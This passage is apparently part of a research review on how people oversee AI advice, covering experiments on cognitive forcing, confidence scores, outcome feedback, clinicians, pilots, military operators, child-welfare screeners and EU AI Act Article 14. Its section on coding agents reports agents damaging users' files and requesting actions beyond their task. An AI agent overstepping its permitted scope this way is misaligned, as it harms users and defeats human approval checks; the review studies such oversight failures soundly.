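Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right choices when the AI was wrong, but people working without AI did far better still on those questions. Across all questions, the forcing designs did no better than immediate explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that forcing also made people follow right suggestions less often. The designs therefore seem to have made people more sceptical generally, without making them much better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. That could still be useful to an airline, since clearing a faulty engine is usually much worse than delaying a sound one.

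Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it, but the average ratings for cognitive forcing support this only weakly. On a five-point scale, people rated their willingness to use the system at 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without it, and their trust at 3.72 and 3.91. Neither difference was statistically significant. They did find the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64). The stronger evidence is that participants who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. An airline that chose the interface its supervisors preferred could therefore make a poor choice.

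Participants who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than the rest. When the AI was wrong, the share of them who both removed the right ingredient and chose the best replacement rose from 2% to 11%. Among the other participants, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. Both groups became better at finding the ingredient to remove.

Forcing also takes time. A 30-second wait for each of forty aircraft would add 20 minutes to a supervisor's shift, and the supervisor could spend each wait looking at something else. Requiring an initial decision at least produces a record of what the supervisor thought before seeing the recommendation.

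Supervisors may also engage more if they have a stronger reason to. In another of their maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues offered 114 people a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer. People followed fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. The airline may be creating the opposite incentive if overriding a recommendation takes an hour of paperwork and accepting it takes one click.

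### Showing where the system is unreliable

A supervisor who can't examine every recommendation closely could use confidence scores to decide which ones to check. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested how much the quality of those scores matters. They had 184 people answer 20 logic puzzles. After each answer, participants saw a suggestion from a simulated AI, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on half the puzzles.

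On eight puzzles, the label matched the quality of the suggestion, with high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one. On seven, the labels were reversed, and on the other five the AI expressed medium confidence. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the labels matched and by only 2 when they were reversed. The reversed labels led people to accept wrong answers given with high confidence and dismiss right ones given with low confidence.

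Fregosi and colleagues call the matching labels "calibrated", but they use the word more strictly than usual. In the usual sense, about four in ten answers with a calibrated score of 0.6 are wrong, and the score doesn't show which ones. The matching labels separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, so real scores would probably help less. Participants also saw the puzzles in a fixed order, and different puzzles had different kinds of label, which could account for part of the gap. The experiment had no group without labels, so it can't show whether labels are better than none.

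Real confidence scores can fail to warn people when the AI is wrong. In Cohen and colleagues' LSAT experiment, the AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, and students who saw the probabilities did no better than those who saw only the answer. In the beer-review task in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, most of the AI's errors came with low confidence scores.

Confidence scores from different AI systems can also be hard to compare. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI partners. On some questions, the players first agreed on an answer and then saw answers, confidence scores and explanations from two AIs. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with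 87%. Teams were right 52.3% of the time when they chose an answer because of the confidence scores, compared with 92.4% when they relied on their own knowledge. The 52.3% figure is uncertain because teams rarely based a decision on the scores.

Another approach is to show how the system performed on similar past cases. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance in an experiment with 272 participants. Showing the AI's record on similar cases improved decisions, especially when the AI was confident but wrong, while showing its overall accuracy did not. Participants who made better decisions did not report understanding the system better.

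Such a record could remind the airline's supervisor that the engine system is only 65% accurate with new sensors. That accuracy rate alone wouldn't justify an override, but it would show which recommendations deserve a closer look. A record showing that the system is usually wrong in cases like the current one could justify an override.

The system's record on a narrower group of cases is more relevant but less reliable. Suppose the display shows that the system was right in only four of the ten most similar cases. A system with a true accuracy of 65% in such cases would get four or fewer right about one time in ten by chance, so a supervisor who overrides it could be overriding a system that is usually right.

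Designers can also describe a system's weaknesses in words, such as "unreliable just after a sensor replacement". Rieger and colleagues (2025) found that explaining an AI's weaknesses improved human–AI performance in a dynamic control task. The warning about unusual apartments in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiment was similar. Both approaches require designers to know where the system fails, so neither helps with a fault that nobody has noticed yet.

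### Learning from outcomes

Supervisors could learn to recognise a system's mistakes if they found out which recommendations had been wrong. Most experiments don't give participants this chance. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, which had found that people with AI help did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, gave no practice, and didn't tell participants afterwards which decisions were correct. Only ten studies gave this outcome feedback in any condition.

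Berger and colleagues then compared human-AI synergy with and without feedback. The figures are in standard deviations, and a positive figure means that people and AI together did better than either alone.

| Conditions | Number of results | Synergy | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outcome feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Outcome feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no outcome feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
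| Explanations and outcome feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The last two rows suggest that explanations help when people can learn from feedback what a bad one looks like. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, so these results don't establish that the combination produces synergy. There is stronger evidence that explanations work better with feedback than without it. Berger and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

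This evidence is correlational, because none of the 74 studies varied whether participants got outcome feedback. The experiments compared in the table also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Researchers who gave feedback might, for example, have chosen tasks on which people were as good as the AI, where synergy is more likely anyway. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the other factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, and the effects kept the same direction. That makes the finding more credible, but a factor that nobody recorded could still explain it. The 24 results with both explanations and feedback also come from at most ten studies, so one or two unusual experiments could strongly affect the estimate.

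In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, participants got outcome feedback and achieved synergy whether or not they also got explanations. In a comparison between studies, this result would count in favour of combining explanations with feedback, even though the explanations had added nothing.

Averages over a whole session may also hide learning, since they combine early mistakes with later improvement. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had case-by-case data, participants learned to side with a more accurate AI only when they had informative signals.

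Over several rounds, the trivia players got better at choosing between their two AI partners. When the partners disagreed and one was right, teams chose the right one 27.1% of the time at the start and 75.0% at the end. Over the whole tournament, the teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Picking the right AI answer whenever there was one would have scored 77.6%, so the teams added knowledge of their own.

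Gor and colleagues had no comparison group that played without learning the results, and the topics and AI partners changed between rounds, so feedback may not explain all of the improvement. The players also relied on some poor cues, tending to choose explanations that contained quotations or repeated words from the question, although coherent reasoning was a better sign of a right answer.

Berger and colleagues note that people learn little from late or unreliable feedback. The airline's supervisors soon hear about unnecessary groundings but may never hear about a wrong clearance. If they learned only from this feedback, they would become more sceptical of groundings and go on trusting clearances, even though a wrong clearance is more dangerous than a wrong grounding.

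The airline could instead have supervisors practise on past flights, judging each recommendation and then immediately learning what mechanics had found in the engine. The cases would have to include cleared aircraft that the airline had inspected at random, or supervisors would get no practice at recognising a wrong clearance.

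## What trained operators do with machine advice

Most participants in the experiments on explanations were online workers or students who had no training in the task and were not responsible for a real patient or aircraft. Trained operators might do better because they know the subject, may have information that the machine lacks, and are responsible for the result. But they are also busy, and they have little reason to check a system that has worked well for months.

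Many studies give professionals a recommendation or a score without any reasons. These studies show how experts treat advice, but not whether an explanation would have changed what they did.

### Explanations for clinicians

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. They read each patient's symptoms, examination findings and laboratory results, looked at the chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused the patient's breathing to fail. They judged two cases without AI and six with an AI's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw image explanations of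 the predictions.

Clinicians working alone were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far the AI moved them from that figure.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about two of the 11 points lost with the biased model, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% interval runs from 2.7 points of further harm to 7.2 points of benefit, so the explanations may have helped somewhat, but they did not make up the loss.

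According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted that the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. So the explanations looked different when the model was wrong, but the accuracy figures can't show whether clinicians overlooked the highlighting, misunderstood it or followed the advice anyway.

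Explanations also added little for specialists reading scans. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. The improvement from adding the heat map was not significant. As in Haag's meta-analysis of mostly non-expert participants, nearly all the benefit came from the prediction.

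These studies don't directly compare how experts and lay people read explanations. In the experiment that the review rates as the most rigorous, 118 non-experts understood, trusted and liked counterfactual explanations more than two kinds of feature attribution. The review also cites a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heat maps highly for clarity and trust, but the survey did not test the clinicians' decisions.

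### Explanations for operators of vehicles and aircraft

Military researchers use "transparency" to mean information about a system's actions, reasoning and uncertainty. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants played the role of an operator directing several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. The recommended plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as what the commander wanted.

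*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department, describes the three versions of the display that participants used. The basic version showed only the plans. The second added the agent's reasons, such as the speed, coverage and capabilities of each vehicle. The third also showed uncertainties, such as how fog would affect speed. Participants accepted correct recommendations about 76% of the time with the basic display, 87% with reasons, and 89% with reasons and uncertainties.

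Overall performance, which also depended on rejecting wrong plans, improved with transparency as well. Participants did not take longer or report a higher workload. They trusted the agent more only when the display included uncertainty, although most of the gain in accepting right plans came one step earlier, when the display added the reasons.

This result is more favorable to explanations than those of most laboratory studies, and the task design may be the reason. Participants received intelligence messages relevant to choosing a plan. If the agent's reasons covered only speed, coverage and vehicle capabilities, a participant could compare them with the messages and see what the agent had left out. An airline supervisor could do the same with a list of the readings behind a grounding, if the list made it obvious that the system had no information about the new temperature sensor.

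Bhaskara found five studies that had varied the agent's transparency. Showing operators the agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but further detail made performance worse in some of the studies. In an experiment on routing a convoy, the agent recommended a change of route because of dense fog. Adding the age of the fog report seemed to make operators less certain how to interpret the advice.

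Qualified pilots had a worse experience with transparency than Mercado's participants. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 US Army aviators on a simulator with four simultaneous tasks. When a model estimated that a pilot's workload was too high, automation could take over part of the work. Some displays showed the state of the automation and the rationale for it, and others hid both.

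The transparent displays increased workload and made pilots less efficient at multitasking. When the display hid the automation's rationale, pilots understood the situation better and could better anticipate what would happen next. Transparency alone did not significantly raise trust. Whether pilots could choose to hand over a task or had the automation forced on them mattered more. When they had a choice, they relied on the automation more appropriately and spent less time monitoring it. Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the rationale by default and letting pilots call it up.

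The two results may differ because of the tasks rather than the participants' expertise. Mercado's participants had to choose between two plans, so the agent's reasons bore directly on the decision. The aviators already had four tasks to keep going, and reading about the automation was in effect a fifth. The airline's supervisor sits at a desk with a decision to make, which is closer to the first case, but the work may become more like the aviators' when forty aircraft are waiting.

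### When a reliable system starts to fail

The other medical experiments here tested recommendations without explanations. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a system that people have good reason to trust breaks down. The 48 participants were 30 physicians, most still in specialist training, and 18 final-year medical students. Each listened to 40 heartbeat recordings and classified them as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, which was true of the published system on which they had based the figure.

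The researchers then made the AI worse. It was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the sound and its picture also came from different recordings, a further sign that something had broken.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They rejected some of the AI's advice, since anyone who followed every recommendation in the last block would have scored zero. But from the second block onwards, they were less accurate with the AI than participants had been before seeing its advice. A participant who realised that the AI was always wrong in the last block could have got every case right by choosing the opposite of each recommendation.

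Only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. The figure rose to 37.5% when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed.

Half the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, a form of cognitive forcing. In the last block, this group was right 52% of the time and the other group 65%, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. People in the forcing group gave up their own answers, which were often right, for the AI's.

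A loss of self-confidence may explain this. Participants who answered first were as accurate on their own at the end as at the beginning, but their confidence ratings fell, and did so sooner than their trust in the AI. When the AI repeatedly disagreed with them, they seem to have blamed their own hearing. Schlicker and colleagues offer this explanation tentatively, and suggest that the 96% figure may have encouraged participants to doubt themselves. An airline that advertises its system's accuracy to supervisors could have the same effect on them unless it keeps the figure up to date.

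The experiment has limits. Heart sounds are hard to classify, participants had no patient to examine, and the accuracy of real systems rarely falls to zero within 40 cases. Everyone completed the four blocks in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed to the decline, although the stable unaided accuracy counts against this. A slower or smaller decline in a system used at work would probably be harder to notice.

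Qazi and colleagues ran two randomised trials on mistakes by language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. For half the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

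Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. These averages cover all six cases, so the effect was probably larger on the three with flawed advice. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the second group would have scored about 62% on the other three.

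A course on AI did not fully protect physicians in the trial from the AI's mistakes. The course may still have reduced the harm, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice.

The second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 physicians with AI training. Each worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw two cues, ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green light rating each recommendation. The researchers calculated the rating by averaging the verdicts of three language models from different families.

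Physicians who saw the two cues, an accuracy figure and a colored light, scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the cues together, but the light is the more likely cause, because a single accuracy figure can't show which three recommendations are wrong. The light depends on other models catching the error, and they may catch one planted by a researcher more easily than one that language models tend to share. If they miss a shared error, a green light would falsely reassure the physician.

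### Advice that experts discount

Experts also neglect good advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with or without an AI's probabilities for each disease, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, but seeing them did not improve the radiologists' average performance, while seeing the clinical history did. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

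The average effect combines gains and losses. AI help improved diagnoses when the AI was very confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. It also improved the diagnoses of radiologists who were unsure of a case and worsened those of radiologists who were already confident.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both were based largely on the same X-ray.

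An engine example shows the second mistake. Suppose a fault and no fault are equally likely at first, and a high vibration reading makes a fault four times as likely as no fault. The supervisor sees the reading and puts the odds of a fault at 4 to 1, or 80%. The system, using only the same reading, also reports 80%. Its report adds no information, so the supervisor should stay at 80%. A supervisor who treats the report as fresh evidence multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, or 94%. One who also gives the system too little weight, so that its report only doubles the odds, reaches 8 to 1, or 89%, and is still too confident.

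Agarwal and colleagues prove that people who only underweight the AI's advice would still do better with it than without it. The advice can do harm when people treat evidence that overlaps with their own as independent. They conclude that, unless training can correct these errors, few cases should go to a radiologist with AI help, and the rest should go to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone. The radiologists saw only probabilities, so the experiment did not test whether an explanation would have shown them how much of the AI's evidence they had already used.

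These radiologists relied too little on a good system, whereas Schlicker's participants relied too much on a broken one. The two findings are compatible if experts' reliance changes less than the machine's accuracy does. Lee and See would call this poor resolution.

People have died in military settings both when operators deferred to faulty systems and when they rejected correct ones. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which faults in a Patriot missile battery's automatic identification system, and an organisation that deferred to it by default, contributed to three deaths. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected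 the identification.

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people's background in AI affects their reliance on it. Their participants were 9,000 members of the public in nine countries, not trained operators. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

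People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after receiving its advice. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this to mean that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But these rates include all changes, even those from wrong to right, so they measure reliance rather than overreliance.

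Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all the rounds counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
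| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch to right AI advice, as a share of all the rounds counted | 45.1% | 44.4% |

By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public did. The adjusted figures allow for differences in age, sex, background in AI, attitudes to AI and accuracy in practice rounds. Cadets also changed their answers more often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The description made little difference to the public.

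The last row may not measure aversion to algorithms, although Kahn and colleagues interpret it as showing equal aversion in the two groups. They describe the analysis as covering advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. But it includes 516 rounds for the cadets, which is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice of any kind that would be expected by chance, about 524 (236 cadets, five easy rounds each, AI advice in four of nine conditions). The row therefore seems to include people who were already right and had nothing to change.

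The finding that cadets overrelied on AI less often than the public is better supported, though its cause is unclear. Their courses on AI and military decisions may explain it, but so may the academy's selection of cadets, or the fact that they answered three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI's mistakes familiar. The result may not apply to officers in combat, because the cadets were students identifying aircraft on a screen for a tiny amount of course credit.

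### What the call workers knew

The best evidence that workers catch a machine's errors comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses government records to score the risk to each child from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child being removed from home was high enough, the tool marked the call for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

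The county later discovered that a fault had been feeding the tool wrong data, often zeros in place of a family's real history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores workers should have seen and compared them with the scores actually displayed.

Workers did take the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it arrived, but the calls they chose afterwards matched the risk scores more closely. They investigated 71% of the calls that should have been labelled mandatory, up from 58% before the tool.

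Even so, their decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the scores they saw. Among calls shown with a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. More than half of the investigated calls with scores that were too low led the county to provide services to the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated calls in this range. Workers also investigated 66% of all calls marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those that the fault had marked by mistake. They were less successful with other inflated scores, which showed no clear pattern.

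They could do this because they had information and experience that the tool lacked. They had heard the call, which the tool did not use. They could look up the family's history in the county's records, where it was correct even when the tool had read it as zero. They had also done the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to judge a family from those records.

Workers could do all this without noticing that the tool was broken. A worker who heard an alarming call and saw a long history of earlier reports would want to investigate whether the screen showed 12 or 19. Schlicker's participants, by contrast, had only a recording, a few facts about the patient and a recommendation, so when they doubted their own hearing they had nothing else to consult.

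The tool showed scores without reasons, and De-Arteaga and colleagues are unsure whether reasons would have helped. If the tool had displayed its inputs, a worker might have noticed the fault by seeing a zero where the records showed five earlier reports. But workers might also have treated the display as a summary and been less likely to open the records.

The study looked back at real decisions, so the researchers could not vary the workers' information to see which part of it mattered. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. The "correct" score is what the model would have produced with good data, not the true risk to the child. The finding also may not last, because workers who join after the tool's arrival never learn to judge a call without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether these workers would catch as many errors.

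### People who approve the actions of AI agents

Software developers are now among the people who supervise AI most intensively. An AI agent can edit files and run commands for hours, and many agents ask the user to approve each risky step. In principle, these agents take such steps only if the user approves.

Users often switch approvals off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that missing or poorly informed review by the user had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions had gone through automatically, for example because the user had chosen a mode that allows everything without asking. Approving actions individually can mean answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 cases, including some of those 80, the request did not contain enough information for a sensible decision. For example, a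 request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. The study covered only reports of damage, so it doesn't show how often approval works.

People who do read the requests still let many bad ones through. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants saw requests from agents that were trying to do more than their task allowed. They approved 40% of these requests in one arrangement, 46% in another, and 67% in a third, in which they had written rules beforehand about what the agent could do. Writing rules may not have made people careless, because this group was asked only about actions that their rules had not settled. Still, in the first randomised sample, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the arrangement with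 the lowest approval rate, although only 16 people in that sample used them.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) summarises Anthropic's measurements of agents in everyday use, which suggest that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than less experienced users, but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching the work as a whole and stepping in when it goes wrong. That could be a better use of attention than answering every approval request, but the number of interruptions doesn't show whether users stopped the agent at the right moments.

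Most developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of work with coding agents, found supervising the agent demanding even when it had reduced their workload. The study suggests letting the agent take low-risk actions without approval, asking developers only about risky ones, and making mistakes easy to undo so that developers don't have to catch them all in advance. It also proposes, as a hypothesis for others to test, that the strain of supervising leads developers to approve code they don't fully understand.

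An organisation can check whether its reviewers examine actions carefully before approving them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject an action. It also proposes sending them harmless test requests that contain a serious error, which the system blocks if a reviewer approves them. The airline could use such requests to find out whether the 96% agreement in its log reflects a good system or an inattentive supervisor.

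### What Article 14 expects of people

The EU's AI Act relies on this kind of supervision. Article 14 requires providers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those used in hiring and credit scoring and many of those in medical devices. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system.

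The Act as adopted in 2024 set two starting dates for its high-risk rules: 2 August 2026 for a list of uses that includes hiring and credit, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

The power to override has the most support of these expectations. The call workers used it well, even when they needed a supervisor's approval. But they also had their own evidence about each family, and Article 14 doesn't require the overseer to have such evidence. A person who has the authority to override but sees only what the machine sees is closer to Schlicker's participants.

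The expectation that people will notice malfunctions has the least support. A physician who sees ten cases without learning the right answers has almost no way to tell a system that is 90% accurate from one that has fallen to 60%. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers share the responsibility, because they can monitor thousands of cases and would see changes such as a sudden drop in the proportion of patients the system classifies as abnormal.

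Awareness of automation bias does not seem to be enough of a safeguard on its own. The physicians in Qazi's first trial had just spent 20 hours learning about AI and how to question it, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. The traffic light in the second trial was more effective for physicians with similar training, probably because it marked particular recommendations. Tools for interpreting the output may not be enough either, since the clinicians in Jabbour's study were misled even when explanations showed the model's bias.

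Article 14 sets no performance standard for judging whether oversight is effective. Schlicker and colleagues propose counting oversight as successful if people with the AI do better than the AI alone, or if they do no worse than people without it. These criteria gave opposite results in the last block of their experiment, where participants were right 58% of the time and the AI was always wrong. Oversight easily met the first criterion but failed the second, because the same people would have made better diagnoses without the AI.
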